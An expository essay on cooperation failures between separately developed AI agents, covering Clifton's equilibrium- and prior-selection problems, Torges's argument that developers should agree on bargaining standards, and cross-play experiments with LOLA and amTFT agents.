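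Suppose two teams train populations of agents separately, one until every agent takes turns and the other until every agent follows the twelve-to-seven schedule. Each population is fair by its own standard, and stable because an agent that dares out of turn is punished and gains nothing. Then an agent from the first population, as player 1, meets one from the second, as player 2. Over 38 rounds the first plans to dare 19 times and the second 24 times, a total of 43, so they must collide at least five times. Each sees the other daring out of turn and punishes it by daring more, which causes more collisions. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, later produced clashes of this kind between separately trained agents.

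Clifton calls this the *equilibrium selection problem*. There are several stable combinations of strategies, and each party may play its part of a different one. This can happen even when the developers agree on what is fair. Suppose both teams prefer taking turns, but one starts with player 1 and the other with player 2. If the first team's agent is player 1 and the second team's agent is player 2, both dare in the odd rounds and yield in the even ones, so they collide in every odd round.

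An agent might try to work out its partner's idea of fairness during play, without any agreement between developers. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) argues that many algorithms for learning alongside other learners approximate a Stackelberg strategy, the best strategy for a player who commits first and expects the other to adapt. In Chicken, two such players collide. The paper proposes that agents instead search for a suitable welfare function and optimise it. This should help most against an opponent whose policy is already fixed. But an agent that reliably adapts to fixed opponents gives opponents a reason to fix their policies first, as in the commitment race.

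### Different beliefs about a threat

Agents that agree on what is fair may still disagree about the facts, because each has private information about its own payoffs, abilities and commitments that the others have to guess. The usual tool here is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each player has one of several possible "types" and does as well as it can given how likely it thinks the other players' types are. This normally requires all players to start from the same probabilities, called a common *prior*. Economists can often assume one in a model, but Clifton saw no reason to expect one among agents from different developers, and called this difficulty the *prior selection problem*.

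His example is a threat. One agent, the threatener, tells another, the target, that it will do something terrible unless the target hands over some resources. The threatener may or may not be able to commit itself to carrying out the threat, and the target can't tell which. Let $c$ be what conceding costs the target, $h$ what it suffers if the threat is carried out, and $p$ the probability it gives to the threat being real. Refusing has an expected cost of $ph$, so the target concedes only if

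$$c < p\,h, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{h}.$$

A threatener that can commit will make the threat only if it expects the target to concede, because carrying it out is the worst outcome for both. It does not know $p$, so it relies on its own estimate, $q$, and makes the threat if $q > c/h$. The threat is then carried out exactly when

$$q > \frac{c}{h} > p.$$

Suppose the target loses 20 if it concedes and 100 if the threat is carried out. It concedes only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is real. The threatener believes the target puts that chance at 30%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target actually puts the chance at 10%, so it expects to lose 10 by refusing, compared with a certain loss of 20 by conceding. It refuses and loses 100, even though both sides calculated correctly.

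| Threatener's estimate of the target's figure | Target's actual figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The target concedes and loses 20 |
| 10% | 10% | No threat |
| 10% | 30% | No threat, though one would have worked |
| 30% | 10% | The target refuses and loses 100 |

If the two figures always match, nobody ever carries out a threat, even if the figures are inaccurate. A shared figure of 10% would deter the threatener even if the true chance were 90%. But the target is much better off with a shared figure of 10% than 30%, so the parties have opposing interests in what it should be.

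The calculation works only if bluffing is easy and common, which seems plausible when a threat takes only a message. If only agents that could commit themselves made threats, the target would know that any threat was real and would have to abandon its 10% estimate.

Sharing information, which could in principle have kept Fearon's states from war, may not help here, because agents with different priors can see all the same evidence and still disagree about what it means. Clifton adds that different priors are only a special case, since two agents may have entirely different ideas of what game they are playing.

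### Beliefs that evidence cannot correct

Even extensive experience might not bring the 30% and the 10% together, as Clifton explained in February 2021 in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. A model of another agent is *unidentifiable* if no amount of data from the situation at hand can distinguish it from some rival model. *Weak identifiability* is the more general problem that the available data hardly distinguish the rival models.

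He uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder some share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often refuse low offers, even though a small share is better than nothing. A responder may refuse because they hate being treated unfairly, or because they want to build a reputation so that people will offer them more in future.

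Take an offer $s$, as a fraction of the pot, and count anything below 0.4 as unfair. Let $F$ be how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and $I$ how much future benefit it expects from refusing one. Accepting an unfair offer is then worth $s - F$ and refusing it is worth $I$, so the responder accepts only if

$$s > F + I.$$

An observer can learn the sum of $F$ and $I$ from the responder's behaviour, but not their separate values. Suppose one model of the responder has $F = 0.15$ and $I = 0.05$, and another has $F = 0.05$ and $I = 0.15$. Both predict that it will refuse anything below 0.2 and accept anything above. Even after a million games, the observer's relative probabilities for the two models would be the same as at the start.

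This can do harm only when the proposer and responder play a game that both know will never be repeated. The expected future benefit then disappears, and only $F$ matters. In Clifton's example the true value of $F$ is 0.15. A proposer that finds the two models equally likely can offer just over 0.15, which the responder will accept under either model, and keep nearly 0.85. Offering just over 0.05 would leave it nearly 0.95 if the responder accepted, but it sees only an even chance of that, so it would expect about 0.475 on average. It therefore makes the higher offer, and the responder accepts.

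A proposer that gives 90% probability to the wrong model values the low offer at $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, slightly more than 0.85, so it makes that offer. The responder refuses, and both get nothing. This failure requires the proposer to start out at least 89.5% sure of the wrong model, and Clifton acknowledges that he set up the example to favor it. He argues that watching more games will not help an agent that does start there.

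Watching the responder in games it knew to be one-off would reveal $F$ directly. But there may be no such games to watch before a high-stakes encounter between powerful agents, and the agents may be hiding their motives. An agent that refuses bad offers to build a reputation for toughness wants others to think its toughness is built in. Agents also have to model how other agents model them, which adds more possible explanations for the same behaviour. Clifton suggests two partial remedies, which are to choose an agent's initial beliefs about other agents carefully and to train it to keep track of many models that fit the data equally well. Each developer can do both alone, although careful developers working separately may still choose different initial beliefs.

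### Agreements short of a shared agent

If the developers built a single agent together, it would have no other agent to conflict with. Clifton thought it unclear how likely they were to do this, and looked for arrangements that required less cooperation.

The most demanding of these is for developers to choose all their agents' learning algorithms jointly. They would agree on a welfare function and a schedule for how each agent learns to maximise it, and each agent would retaliate if it detected another deviating. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, built algorithms along these lines and called them learning tit-for-tat, after the strategy of cooperating until the other side stops and then retaliating. The plan also covers how agents update their beliefs about the world, so it resolves disagreements about belief as well as about fairness.

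It also depends heavily on detecting cheating. Learning agents constantly make errors and change their behaviour, and one that mistakes an error for cheating will punish a partner that didn't cheat. Clifton himself wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk overview that he didn't think the algorithm had much real-world application. He thought it was useful mainly for showing what designers of such agents would have to consider.

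A more modest agreement would cover only the agents' highest-stakes encounters. The developers would specify how to score the fairness of proposals and what happens to an agent that rejects the fairest one. This requires the agents to share a model of what they are bargaining over. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposed that two agents describe their private models of the situation to each other, combine them into one, and use the combined model to reach an agreement.

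Each agent has an incentive to lie, because it gains if the shared model is skewed in its favour. Clifton's example is a "noisy" game of Chicken, in which each agent sees the payoffs with some random error. Without the new procedure, each agent plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own version of the game, and both dare a quarter of the time. Under the procedure, each reports its version, perhaps with some distortion. If the reports are close enough, the agents average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game, so they can't both dare. If the reports are too far apart, each suspects the other of lying and falls back on its default behaviour, a threat meant to keep the lies small.

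Clifton ran this simulation 1,000 times to find how much distortion each developer would choose to train into its agent. The example illustrates the procedure better than it tests whether refusal deters lying. The agents accepted any difference below $8\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, but could distort their own reports by at most $\sigma$. Even if both lied as much as possible, they would add only $2\sigma$ to the difference, far too little to trigger a refusal by itself. In a harsher version, some refusals would be needed to keep agents honest, and Clifton says the procedure will therefore sometimes fail even between agents that play it perfectly.

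A shared model can also be wrong. Two agents that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm might agree to keep nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers. Or they might agree on an accurate model in which conflict is still the equilibrium, as it can be in Fearon's account of war. Clifton also worried that training agents to specify games and maximise payoffs might make them more single-minded maximisers in general, a long-standing concern in AI safety. The procedure gives developers something fairly definite to agree on, but they would still have to agree that their agents will use it, and on which equilibrium to choose once the agents have a common model.

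The last arrangement deals only with beliefs. Developers could agree on a method by which their agents will calculate a common probability when they need one. Simply averaging the agents' own estimates would invite manipulation. Suppose that both the threatener and the target think there is a 30% chance that the threat is real. If the target claims to think 0%, the average is 15%, and the threat no longer works. Clifton suggests calculating the figure from evidence that both agents can see:

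$$p_t = \arg\min_p\ L(p, H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the data that all the agents have observed up to time $t$, and $L$ is an agreed measure of how badly a probability fits that data. Neither agent has to report anything, so neither can lie about its beliefs. If several models fit the data equally well, the agents would also need to agree on a rule for breaking ties. With weak identifiability, this rule could have a large effect, but sharing it would still keep the agents' probabilities in agreement.

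An agent may not accept the common figure when its own private estimate is different. A target that privately puts the chance at 10% loses by conceding to a threat because the formula gave 30%. Clifton left open how agents would decide when to use such a mechanism. He speculated that a threatener that saw a serious chance of having to carry out its threat might prefer to settle on a common figure first. That makes sense for the threatener, but the target has less reason to agree if the common figure is likely to be higher than its own.

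### Why not release a single agent?

Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on AI alignment research, objected to the framing of Clifton's post in the comments below it. He said the selection problems only exist for agents that do not know who their partners are. Clifton replied that developers could coordinate to make sure their agents did know. Shah answered that in that case they could deploy one agent instead of two, and that even if they had to release two, they could match the agents' priors and equilibria exactly.

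Another commenter offered reasons to want several agents anyway. Separate systems have no single point of failure, and they keep power from concentrating. Developers might also be able to agree on only a small fraction of the situations their agents will meet, and agents can know a good deal about each other and still fail to coordinate.

Shah's objection is strong against the jointly chosen set of algorithms. Developers who agreed on every detail of how their agents learn, and trusted each other to stick to it, would have done much of what a joint project requires. They might still prefer separate agents for the reasons the commenter gave, but their agreement would hardly be easier to reach than one to build a shared agent. The objection is much weaker against the narrower arrangements. Two rival companies could agree on how to calculate the credibility of a threat without sharing their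 models, customers or plans. By Clifton's calculation, that would be enough to stop threats from being carried out, provided the agents used the agreed figure.

Shah also remarked that things should go fairly well if even one of the agents knows its partner, since in a deterministic world no threat would then be carried out. With the numbers above, for example, a target that knew the threat was real would pay 20 to avoid losing 100. But the agent that knows is the one that pays, which gave Kokotajlo's agents a reason not to look at each other's commitments. Developers therefore cannot count on either agent wanting to be the one that knows.

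Shah argued that two agents usually can't both have complete and accurate models of each other, because A's model of B would then contain a model of itself. Michael Dennis, another commenter, said game theorists get around this by giving all the agents beliefs about one common set of possible worlds. Clifton agreed that a common prior avoids the self-reference, but added that somebody still has to choose the prior, which was the problem he had started with.

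Shah's first summary of the post treated the developers as sharing a single goal. He rewrote it, and Clifton approved the new version, but they still differed about emphasis. Shah preferred to treat both selection problems as cases of not knowing enough about the other player, and distrusted solutions that work only for ideal agents. Clifton valued the formal version because it shows that the problem remains even with ideal reasoning. The two views suggest different work for developers. Each developer can train its agent on its own to cope with partners the agent has misjudged, but at least two developers have to agree on a common prior or a common equilibrium.

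## 2021: the case for developers agreeing first

Clifton's arrangements all require developers to settle something before they release their agents. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that it would be a mistake to leave the bargaining to the agents, even though later agents will presumably negotiate much better than the people who built them. He thought developers are in a better position to agree than their agents will be, largely because developers know less about who would gain.

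His argument has six premises:

1. AI systems from separate developers may fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides, with catastrophic results, even if each system does what its developer wants.
2. More capable systems may be unable to repair this later, because training has already fixed their demands and their beliefs about other agents.
3. They may also be unable to choose a common rule for settling disputes, because every rule favours somebody, so choosing one is itself a bargaining problem.
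4. Today's developers do not know which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to quarrel over.
5. Today's developers care more about avoiding disaster than about doing better than one another.
6. Today's developers do not know the full range of possible deals, so they will look for an acceptable one instead of fighting for the best one.

Torges concluded only that developers have a better chance of agreeing than the agents that come after them. He meant his models as illustrations and hoped others would improve on them. Direct criticism of the article is scarce. The most useful tests of its premises are in work by economists and political scientists on bargaining rules and treaties, mostly written before 2000.

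### Could brilliant negotiators still fail?

Torges's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, and both came close to causing one. He argues that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed, because skill at bargaining does not determine which of several good agreements two parties should pick.

A system might refuse an offer even knowing that war would follow, if it had bound itself to refuse unfair offers, as Kokotajlo's two agents did. Torges adds that such a commitment could emerge in a training environment that works like evolution, or that a system could learn it by imitating people. A developer could avoid the danger alone by building a system that accepts every proposal, but everybody else would then offer that system very little, and few developers would want to release it.

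Another objection is that the parties could fight a little and then resume negotiating. Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible. Like Kokotajlo's argument, this reply shows that conflict is possible but not how likely it is.

### What training may already have fixed

A system that fails to reach agreements during training usually earns less reward, so it learns to reach them with its training partners. This training doesn't ensure that it will reach agreements with a system someone else trained. Torges expected most problems to arise between separately developed systems, partly because people from different cultures make different offers in the same bargaining games.

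Clifton's prior selection problem concerns what may happen when two agents start with different beliefs about a threat. Torges adds that in machine learning those beliefs could come from accidents, such as a neural network's random initial weights or the opponents it happened to meet in training. If so, no one chose the beliefs, and the developer may not know what they are.

However, an accidental belief is not a commitment, since a developer that discovers a bad one can retrain the system, and a capable system might notice the problem itself. The premise is much stronger where the system has bound itself, or where it holds enough power that its developer can no longer retrain it. Developers can also cause lock-in. The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in its later work on safe Pareto improvements that humans, as well as AIs, might make commitments that rule such improvements out.

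### Bargaining over how to bargain

If neither system has bound itself, and both see that they hold different ideas of fairness, they could look for a common rule. But if one does better under the Nash rule and the other under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they will disagree about which rule to use. Torges describes these as "incompatibility problems all the way down," since a rule for choosing between rules would also favour one of the systems.

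The economist van Damme (1986) had already found a way to stop this regress under certain conditions. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, each player nominates a bargaining rule. If the two rules award incompatible shares, the players discard every outcome that gives either of them more than that player's own rule awarded. They then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

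In the earlier example, two parties divide ten units, of which the second can use at most six. The first party nominates the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 6.25, and the second nominates the Nash rule, which gives it 5. They then discard every outcome that gives the first party more than 6.25 or the second more than 5. The Nash rule still gives the second party 5. But the most the first party can get has fallen from 10 to 6.25, proportionally more than the second's fall from 6 to 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives the first party only 5.56. In the next rounds it gets 5.26 and then 5.13, and its share keeps falling towards the 5 that the Nash rule would have given it at the start.

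In van Damme's game, the Nash rule is the only one that both players can always nominate without either having a reason to switch. His result covered rules that satisfy a few standard axioms. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained a similar result with a game that allows any bargaining rule and any number of players.

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the game's results are not always Pareto-optimal. If the first party nominates the Nash rule and the second the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they claim 5 and 3.75. These claims are compatible, so the process stops and 1.25 units are wasted. She proposed a modified game that avoids this flaw and reaches the same conclusions about the Nash rule.

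Neither version gives the parties a reason to play the game. The first party gets 5 from it but would get 6.25 if both sides used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead, so it has a reason to propose another procedure. The parties can then disagree about which procedure to use, and the regress continues.

Torges allows that the regress might stop for a less formal reason. Many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to look for axioms that both can accept, and he doubts only that training is sure to produce such systems. This claim is weaker than "all the way down" suggests and closer to what the argument requires, since two agents with no binding commitments and a great deal to lose may well care more about settling on some procedure than about which one they settle on.

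Some sceptics object more broadly that a superintelligence will have every incentive to be good at bargaining and so will not need people to choose its methods. But Torges does not claim that developers are better at bargaining. Any advantage they have would come from the circumstances in which they bargain, and without it they would be stuck in the same regress as their agents.

### Not knowing who would gain

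Suppose two developers can each adopt one of two standards for how their agents bargain. If both adopt standard A, the first developer gets 10 and the second gets 6. If both adopt standard B, the first gets 6 and the second gets 10. If they adopt different standards, their agents clash and both developers get nothing.

A developer that is certain which standard favours it values that standard at 10 and the other at 6, a difference of 4. If it is only 60% sure, the standard it thinks favours it is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$ and the other is worth $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$, so the difference shrinks to 0.8. At 50%, both are worth 8, and the developer doesn't care which standard the developers use, as long as they all use the same one.

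Ignorance also makes insisting riskier. A developer that insists on its favoured standard gets it if the other developer gives way and gets nothing if the other refuses, while accepting the other standard guarantees a less valuable outcome.

| How sure the developer is | Value of its favoured standard | Value of the other standard | Insisting pays if the other gives way with a probability above |
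|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 6.8 | 74% |
| 60% | 8.4 | 7.6 | 90% |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | Never |

Torges expects developers to be near the bottom of this table and their successors near the top. Developers are unsure what they value, which bargaining rule they prefer, what each agreement would lead to, and how these relate to one another, but they are much surer that a catastrophic conflict would be bad.

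The idea has a history outside AI. In a note to *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young distinguishes two kinds of veil. Behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what their own place in it will be. Behind a *veil of uncertainty*, an idea Young takes from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, people know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. Developers are behind the second kind, so they can predict more about how an agreement will affect them than people behind Rawls's veil could.

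It is particularly thin for a clear leader. Suppose one standard divides resources equally and the other divides them according to each side's strength when the agents meet. A developer that expects to stay well ahead knows it would prefer the second, and everyone else knows this too. Some standards have obvious winners even without a leader. For instance, a rule that protects whoever has least would appeal to a developer that expects to be the weaker party.

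Developers can also try to find out which standard favors them. Before agreeing to one, a company could have copies of its agent bargain thousands of times under each standard and see which gives it more. If both companies did this, they might discover that their interests conflict, which would leave them worse off together than if neither had looked. But each would like to know before the other does. A developer that relies on a very capable AI for advice is much like the better-informed successors that Torges worries about.

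Another kind of ignorance makes agreement harder. A party may know which deal it wants but not how long the other side can go without one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes negotiations between states in these terms. States that lose less from having no agreement can hold out longer. According to a passage quoted in student notes at Wikisum, states hold out because they are uncertain which of them is in that position. Developers could easily be ignorant in both ways. They may not know which standard favours them, which helps them agree, or how much their rival fears a conflict, which tempts them to wait.

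### Fear of disaster, and deals nobody has thought of

People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and to treat a huge benefit as little better than a large one. Torges thinks both tendencies help, and that AI systems are less likely to have them. In the example above, suppose a developer is certain that standard A favours it, but values the 10 it would get at only 7. Insisting on A is then worthwhile only if the other developer is more than 6/7 (about 86%) likely to give way, up from 60%.

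Loss aversion can also have the opposite effect, because it depends on what people regard as already theirs. A company that thinks of its own standard as the natural one may see any other standard as a loss. Torges's premise fits some developers better than others. He expects competing national projects to be far more reluctant to join forces than private developers who care about the long-term stakes.

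His remaining reason for optimism comes from Young (1989), *The politics of international regime formation*, a study of how states create institutions to manage natural resources and the environment. Young argues that negotiators who already know every possible deal will use commitments and other tactics to get the one that suits them best. Negotiators who don't know what is possible have to explore together first. They are less likely to end in stalemate, but they may settle for a deal that leaves both worse off than necessary.

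Suppose our two developers have thought of only one way to make their agents compatible, and it would give each of them 5. They have nothing to bargain over and will probably accept it. If they had known about standards A and B, either would have given each of them at least 6, but they might have fought over which to adopt and got nothing. Torges accepts this loss, though he acknowledges that people who want the future to contain as much value as possible might find it too great.

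The evidence from treaties is mixed. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) agree that negotiators often have imperfect information about the possible payoffs, but add that in other cases the parties seem to know their options clearly and strike a deal. They also report that states commonly take two decades or more to agree on the terms of a new arrangement, as happened with Antarctica and the northern fur seal. Developers who do not know the range of possible deals may avoid a stalemate but still take too long to agree.

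### Would developers actually agree?

Torges tests this with a toy model of two developers who both understand the problem, can solve it, and can coordinate with almost no effort. Under these assumptions, they are playing a version of Bach or Stravinsky, and the outcome depends on the order they move in.

If one developer chooses first and the other sees its choice, they will coordinate, since the second gains nothing by choosing differently. With the payoffs above, the first adopts the standard that gives it 10, and the second accepts 6. If they choose at the same time, either result is possible. In that case, one developer could announce a binding choice, and the other would follow. But if each makes a binding announcement before hearing the other's, the commitment race moves from the agents to the companies.

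Repeated play is less reassuring than it sounds. Developers can correct a mismatch in their next release, but one of them may put up with it for a while, hoping that the other will switch. Suppose the first developer uses standard A, under which the second gets 6 per release. The second can adopt A immediately, or use B for one release, get nothing, and see whether the first gives way. If the first does not, the second adopts A from then on. With $N$ releases to come and a probability $q$ that the first gives way, holding out pays if

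$$(N-1)(6 + 4q) > 6N, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{1.5}{N-1}.$$

With two releases to come, holding out for better terms is never worthwhile. With four, it is worthwhile if $q$ is above 50%, and with ten, if $q$ is above 17%. The longer the developers expect to deal with each other, the more tempting it is to hold out.

Fearon made this argument about states in 1998. Political scientists had mostly held that a long future helps states cooperate, because they can retaliate against cheaters. Fearon agreed that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but thought it also gives states a reason to bargain harder over the terms and delay signing. He suggested this might explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory did. He also cited Duncan Snidal's opposing view that the stability of a coordination problem would usually outweigh such concerns.

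A mismatch between two weak systems does little harm, so developers can hold out for the approach they prefer at little risk during the period when experimenting is safest. Holding out becomes much less attractive once a mismatch could be catastrophic, but by then a developer may have already locked in its choice.

Torges thought close races would resemble simultaneous play, because each developer would learn what the other had done only after fixing its own design. In the model, coordination looks nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead. In that case the leader is also most likely to know which standard suits it, so the others would probably coordinate on its terms. A leader far enough ahead may not need to bargain with anyone.

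Torges warns that requiring developers to test each new system in a closed environment against those already in use, before releasing it, may reward whoever deploys first, because later developers would adjust to earlier ones. In the example, going first is worth 10 and going second is worth 6, so a developer certain of its preferred standard would give up anything less than 4 to be first, perhaps by cutting short its safety testing. A developer with no idea which standard favours it would give up nothing. The policy is therefore safest early on, while developers are still fairly uncertain about this.

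Other measures would make agreement easier without rewarding speed. Torges suggests using standards bodies or industry forums, where developers can negotiate several issues at once. If standard A gives one developer 10 and the other 6, the first could concede something worth 2 on another issue, leaving both with 8. Researchers might also identify an arrangement that stands out as the obvious choice.

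### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers who want to prevent conflict between their systems can make the systems compatible or build one system together. Rohin Shah had asked why developers who could agree on every detail would build two systems instead of one. Torges compares the options by what developers would gain after deployment and by the costs of each arrangement. Following economists who study contracts and institutions, he divides these costs into finding partners, bargaining over terms, and governing and enforcing the result.

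| | Separate, compatible systems | One joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The systems still have to bargain, and may still fail | No bargaining between the developers' systems, and less reason to race, but the developers must combine their aims in one system |
| Finding partners | Cheap, since there are few relevant developers and they know each other | Equally cheap |
| Bargaining over terms | Unclear, because exact technical standards are complicated | Unclear, because the institution that builds the system is complicated |
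| Governing and enforcing | Cheap, if neither side gains by leaving the agreement | Expensive, because two organisations have to work as one |

Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world, especially in a close race, though he worries that pooling resources might speed up AI development in general. A joint project would also be harder to abandon than a promise about training. But he expects most developers to prefer compatible systems because they are easier to arrange. He could not think of a case where organisations had merged, or built one system instead of several, purely to solve a coordination problem. Countries that built things together, such as CERN, Concorde and the International Space Station, mostly wanted to share costs or expertise. For coordination problems, countries usually adopt common standards.

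Each additional developer makes a joint project much harder to govern but can adopt an existing standard with little effort. Developers can also adopt only part of a standard, which they cannot do with a merger. Torges would expect a joint system only if there were a few private developers who cared a great deal about the long-term stakes.

The argument that compatible systems cost less depends mostly on the claim that agreements to build them enforce themselves. This is true in Bach or Stravinsky, where a friend who goes to the other concert loses too. Fearon considered such problems unusual. A few international agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, largely enforce themselves, but in most, the parties could gain by cheating and set up ways to prevent it.

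Bargaining policies could easily fall into Fearon's larger group. Suppose developers agree that in a game of Chicken, each agent will back down whenever a public coin flip goes against it. A developer that secretly trains its agent never to back down will win some rounds it should have lost under the agreement, at least until the other developer notices. The agreement is self-enforcing only if the other agent detects and punishes the cheating, and Clifton's learning tit-for-tat had shown how hard detection can be.

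Torges admits the result is theoretical. A company may balk at the cost of carrying out an agreement it has made, or a new chief executive may value the agreement less. He also notes that antitrust law may constrain both kinds of arrangement between companies.

### What developers could agree on

Agreeing directly on priors and decision rules is probably impossible with current methods, because they exist only implicitly in a trained network. Torges suggests that developers agree on features of training instead, such as rewards and environments, or on a separate bargaining module if their systems have one. He gives four examples:

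- *A welfare function* for the systems to maximise together, with policies for recognising and punishing departures from it.
- *A procedure for high-stakes negotiations*, such as Clifton's collaborative game specification, including how to combine the agents' models and which kind of solution to apply.
- *Instructions for human trainers.* Where people approve or disapprove of an agent's behaviour during training, developers could give them the same guidance on how to judge it in bargaining situations.
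- *Written guidelines for the systems themselves* on how to behave in high-stakes bargaining, where developers use instructions in ordinary language to constrain behaviour.

Shared instructions and guidelines are much less demanding than a shared welfare function, since they require no mathematics and reveal little about how a company trains its systems. But two companies could both instruct their trainers to reward agents for refusing unfair offers, and the agents would still clash if the trainers had different ideas of fairness. To prevent this, the instructions would have to specify what counts as unfair, and the developers would again have to choose a welfare function.

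Shah's Alignment Newsletter observed that the agents could choose the solution concept themselves while working out their shared model. Developers would then have one less thing to agree on, but the agents would have to bargain over how to bargain, which Torges wanted to avoid.

### Compatibility without an agreement

Developers might not notice the problem at all. Torges thinks their systems could still turn out compatible, though with less certainty.

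The companies might get their systems to cooperate by trial and error. Early systems would interact badly, each company would adjust its own until they worked well together, and the improvement would carry over to later, more powerful systems. This would require several rounds of releases, clear signs of what went wrong, and progress slow enough for the lessons to remain relevant. Torges suggests that shared training environments or tournaments between laboratories could provide this feedback before release. Even so, weak systems may cooperate simply because they have little to fight over.

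Systems might also be compatible because developers build them in similar ways. Torges doubts that similarity is enough, since the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining rules from different random starting points. Developers might also merge for unrelated reasons, such as combining scarce expertise or sharing the cost of a very large model, but these mergers might not include every developer whose system mattered.

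Finally, an outside company might sell a bargaining module so good that every developer used it. Their systems would then all use the same rule without the developers having negotiated it. Torges says only that this isn't guaranteed to happen. A module that treats both sides alike may be popular until a large developer works out that it would get more under a different rule, which gives it a reason to build its own.

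## 2021 to 2026: experiments with agents trained separately

Torges's case assumes that agents from different developers will disagree about what is fair and therefore fail to reach agreements. In 2021 his evidence came mostly from studies of people. He cites ultimatum game experiments by Henrich and colleagues (2005). Average offers by Western university students were usually 42% to 48% of the money, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. He also cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, which found systematic differences between cultures in how people respond to offers, but not in the offers they make.

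These differences matter here only if people from different cultures do worse when they play each other. Matsumoto and Hwang (2011), whom Torges quotes, report that most studies found less cooperation and more competition between cultures than within them, though a few found no difference. Torges counts this as weak support because the studies don't seem to control carefully for distrust of strangers, which could make people compete harder against a foreigner even when both agree that an even split is fair.

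An experimenter can avoid this problem with software agents, by training them on different ideas of fairness without giving them any attitude towards strangers.

### Four games and two ways of learning

Stastny and colleagues did this in 2021. They trained agents in pairs and then compared two kinds of match. In *self-play*, an agent meets the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, it meets an agent from a separate training run, as it would if another company had built its opponent. They used four games:

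- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
- **The Coin Game.** A red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. If both grab everything, the gains and losses cancel out. Both do better if each takes only their own colour.
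- **Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.** This is Anna and Boris's game, played many times, with payoffs of (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky.
- **The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game.** Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "Cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement" coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total, but one player gains more from it. A rule that cares about equality would let the other player take a Disagreement coin now and then.

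The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have only one outcome that looks like cooperation. The other two games are bargaining problems with several defensible outcomes.

The researchers trained agents with two algorithms that were already known to produce cooperation. The first, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), takes into account that the opponent is learning too. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the adjustable settings of the two agents, agent 1 repeatedly changes its settings by

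$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big]^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 ,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ control the size of the steps. The first term is ordinary learning, a step towards a higher payoff. The second term moves agent 1 towards settings that will lead agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1. Nobody tells a LOLA agent what is fair.

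The other algorithm, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), requires an explicit welfare function. It trains one policy that maximises this function together with a partner and another that keeps the partner's reward as low as possible. The agent cooperates until it calculates that the partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and then punishes the partner. Some agents used the total payoff as their welfare function, and others subtracted from it a penalty for inequality, equal to a constant times the gap between the players' recent rewards.

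Comparing the games required a measure of success that did not favour either idea of fairness. For each welfare function $w$ that they used in a game, the researchers took its value when cooperation fails, $F_w$, and its best possible value, $B_w$. They measured how far a result $\pi$ got from the first towards the second, and kept the highest of these scores:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w}\ \frac{w(\pi) - F_w}{B_w - F_w}$$

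A pair that always goes to Bach scores 1, because this is the best result under the utilitarian rule. A pair that always goes to Stravinsky also scores 1 if the penalty for inequality is large enough, and a pair that always goes to different concerts scores 0. The score therefore measures how much the players waste and does not show which of them got their way.

### What happened in cross-play

In games with one cooperative outcome, agents trained with either algorithm typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when agents from separate runs had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

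In the concert game, some pairs of LOLA agents learned to go to Bach and others to Stravinsky, even though nobody had given them different values. Each pair did well together, but agents from different pairs often failed to meet. This supports Torges's doubt that similar training methods would be enough to make agents compatible.

With amTFT, the size of the loss depended on which player held which rule. These are the cross-play scores in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, including a third type of agent that accepts both rules:

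| One agent's rule | Other agent: total payoff | Other agent: penalises inequality | Other agent: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

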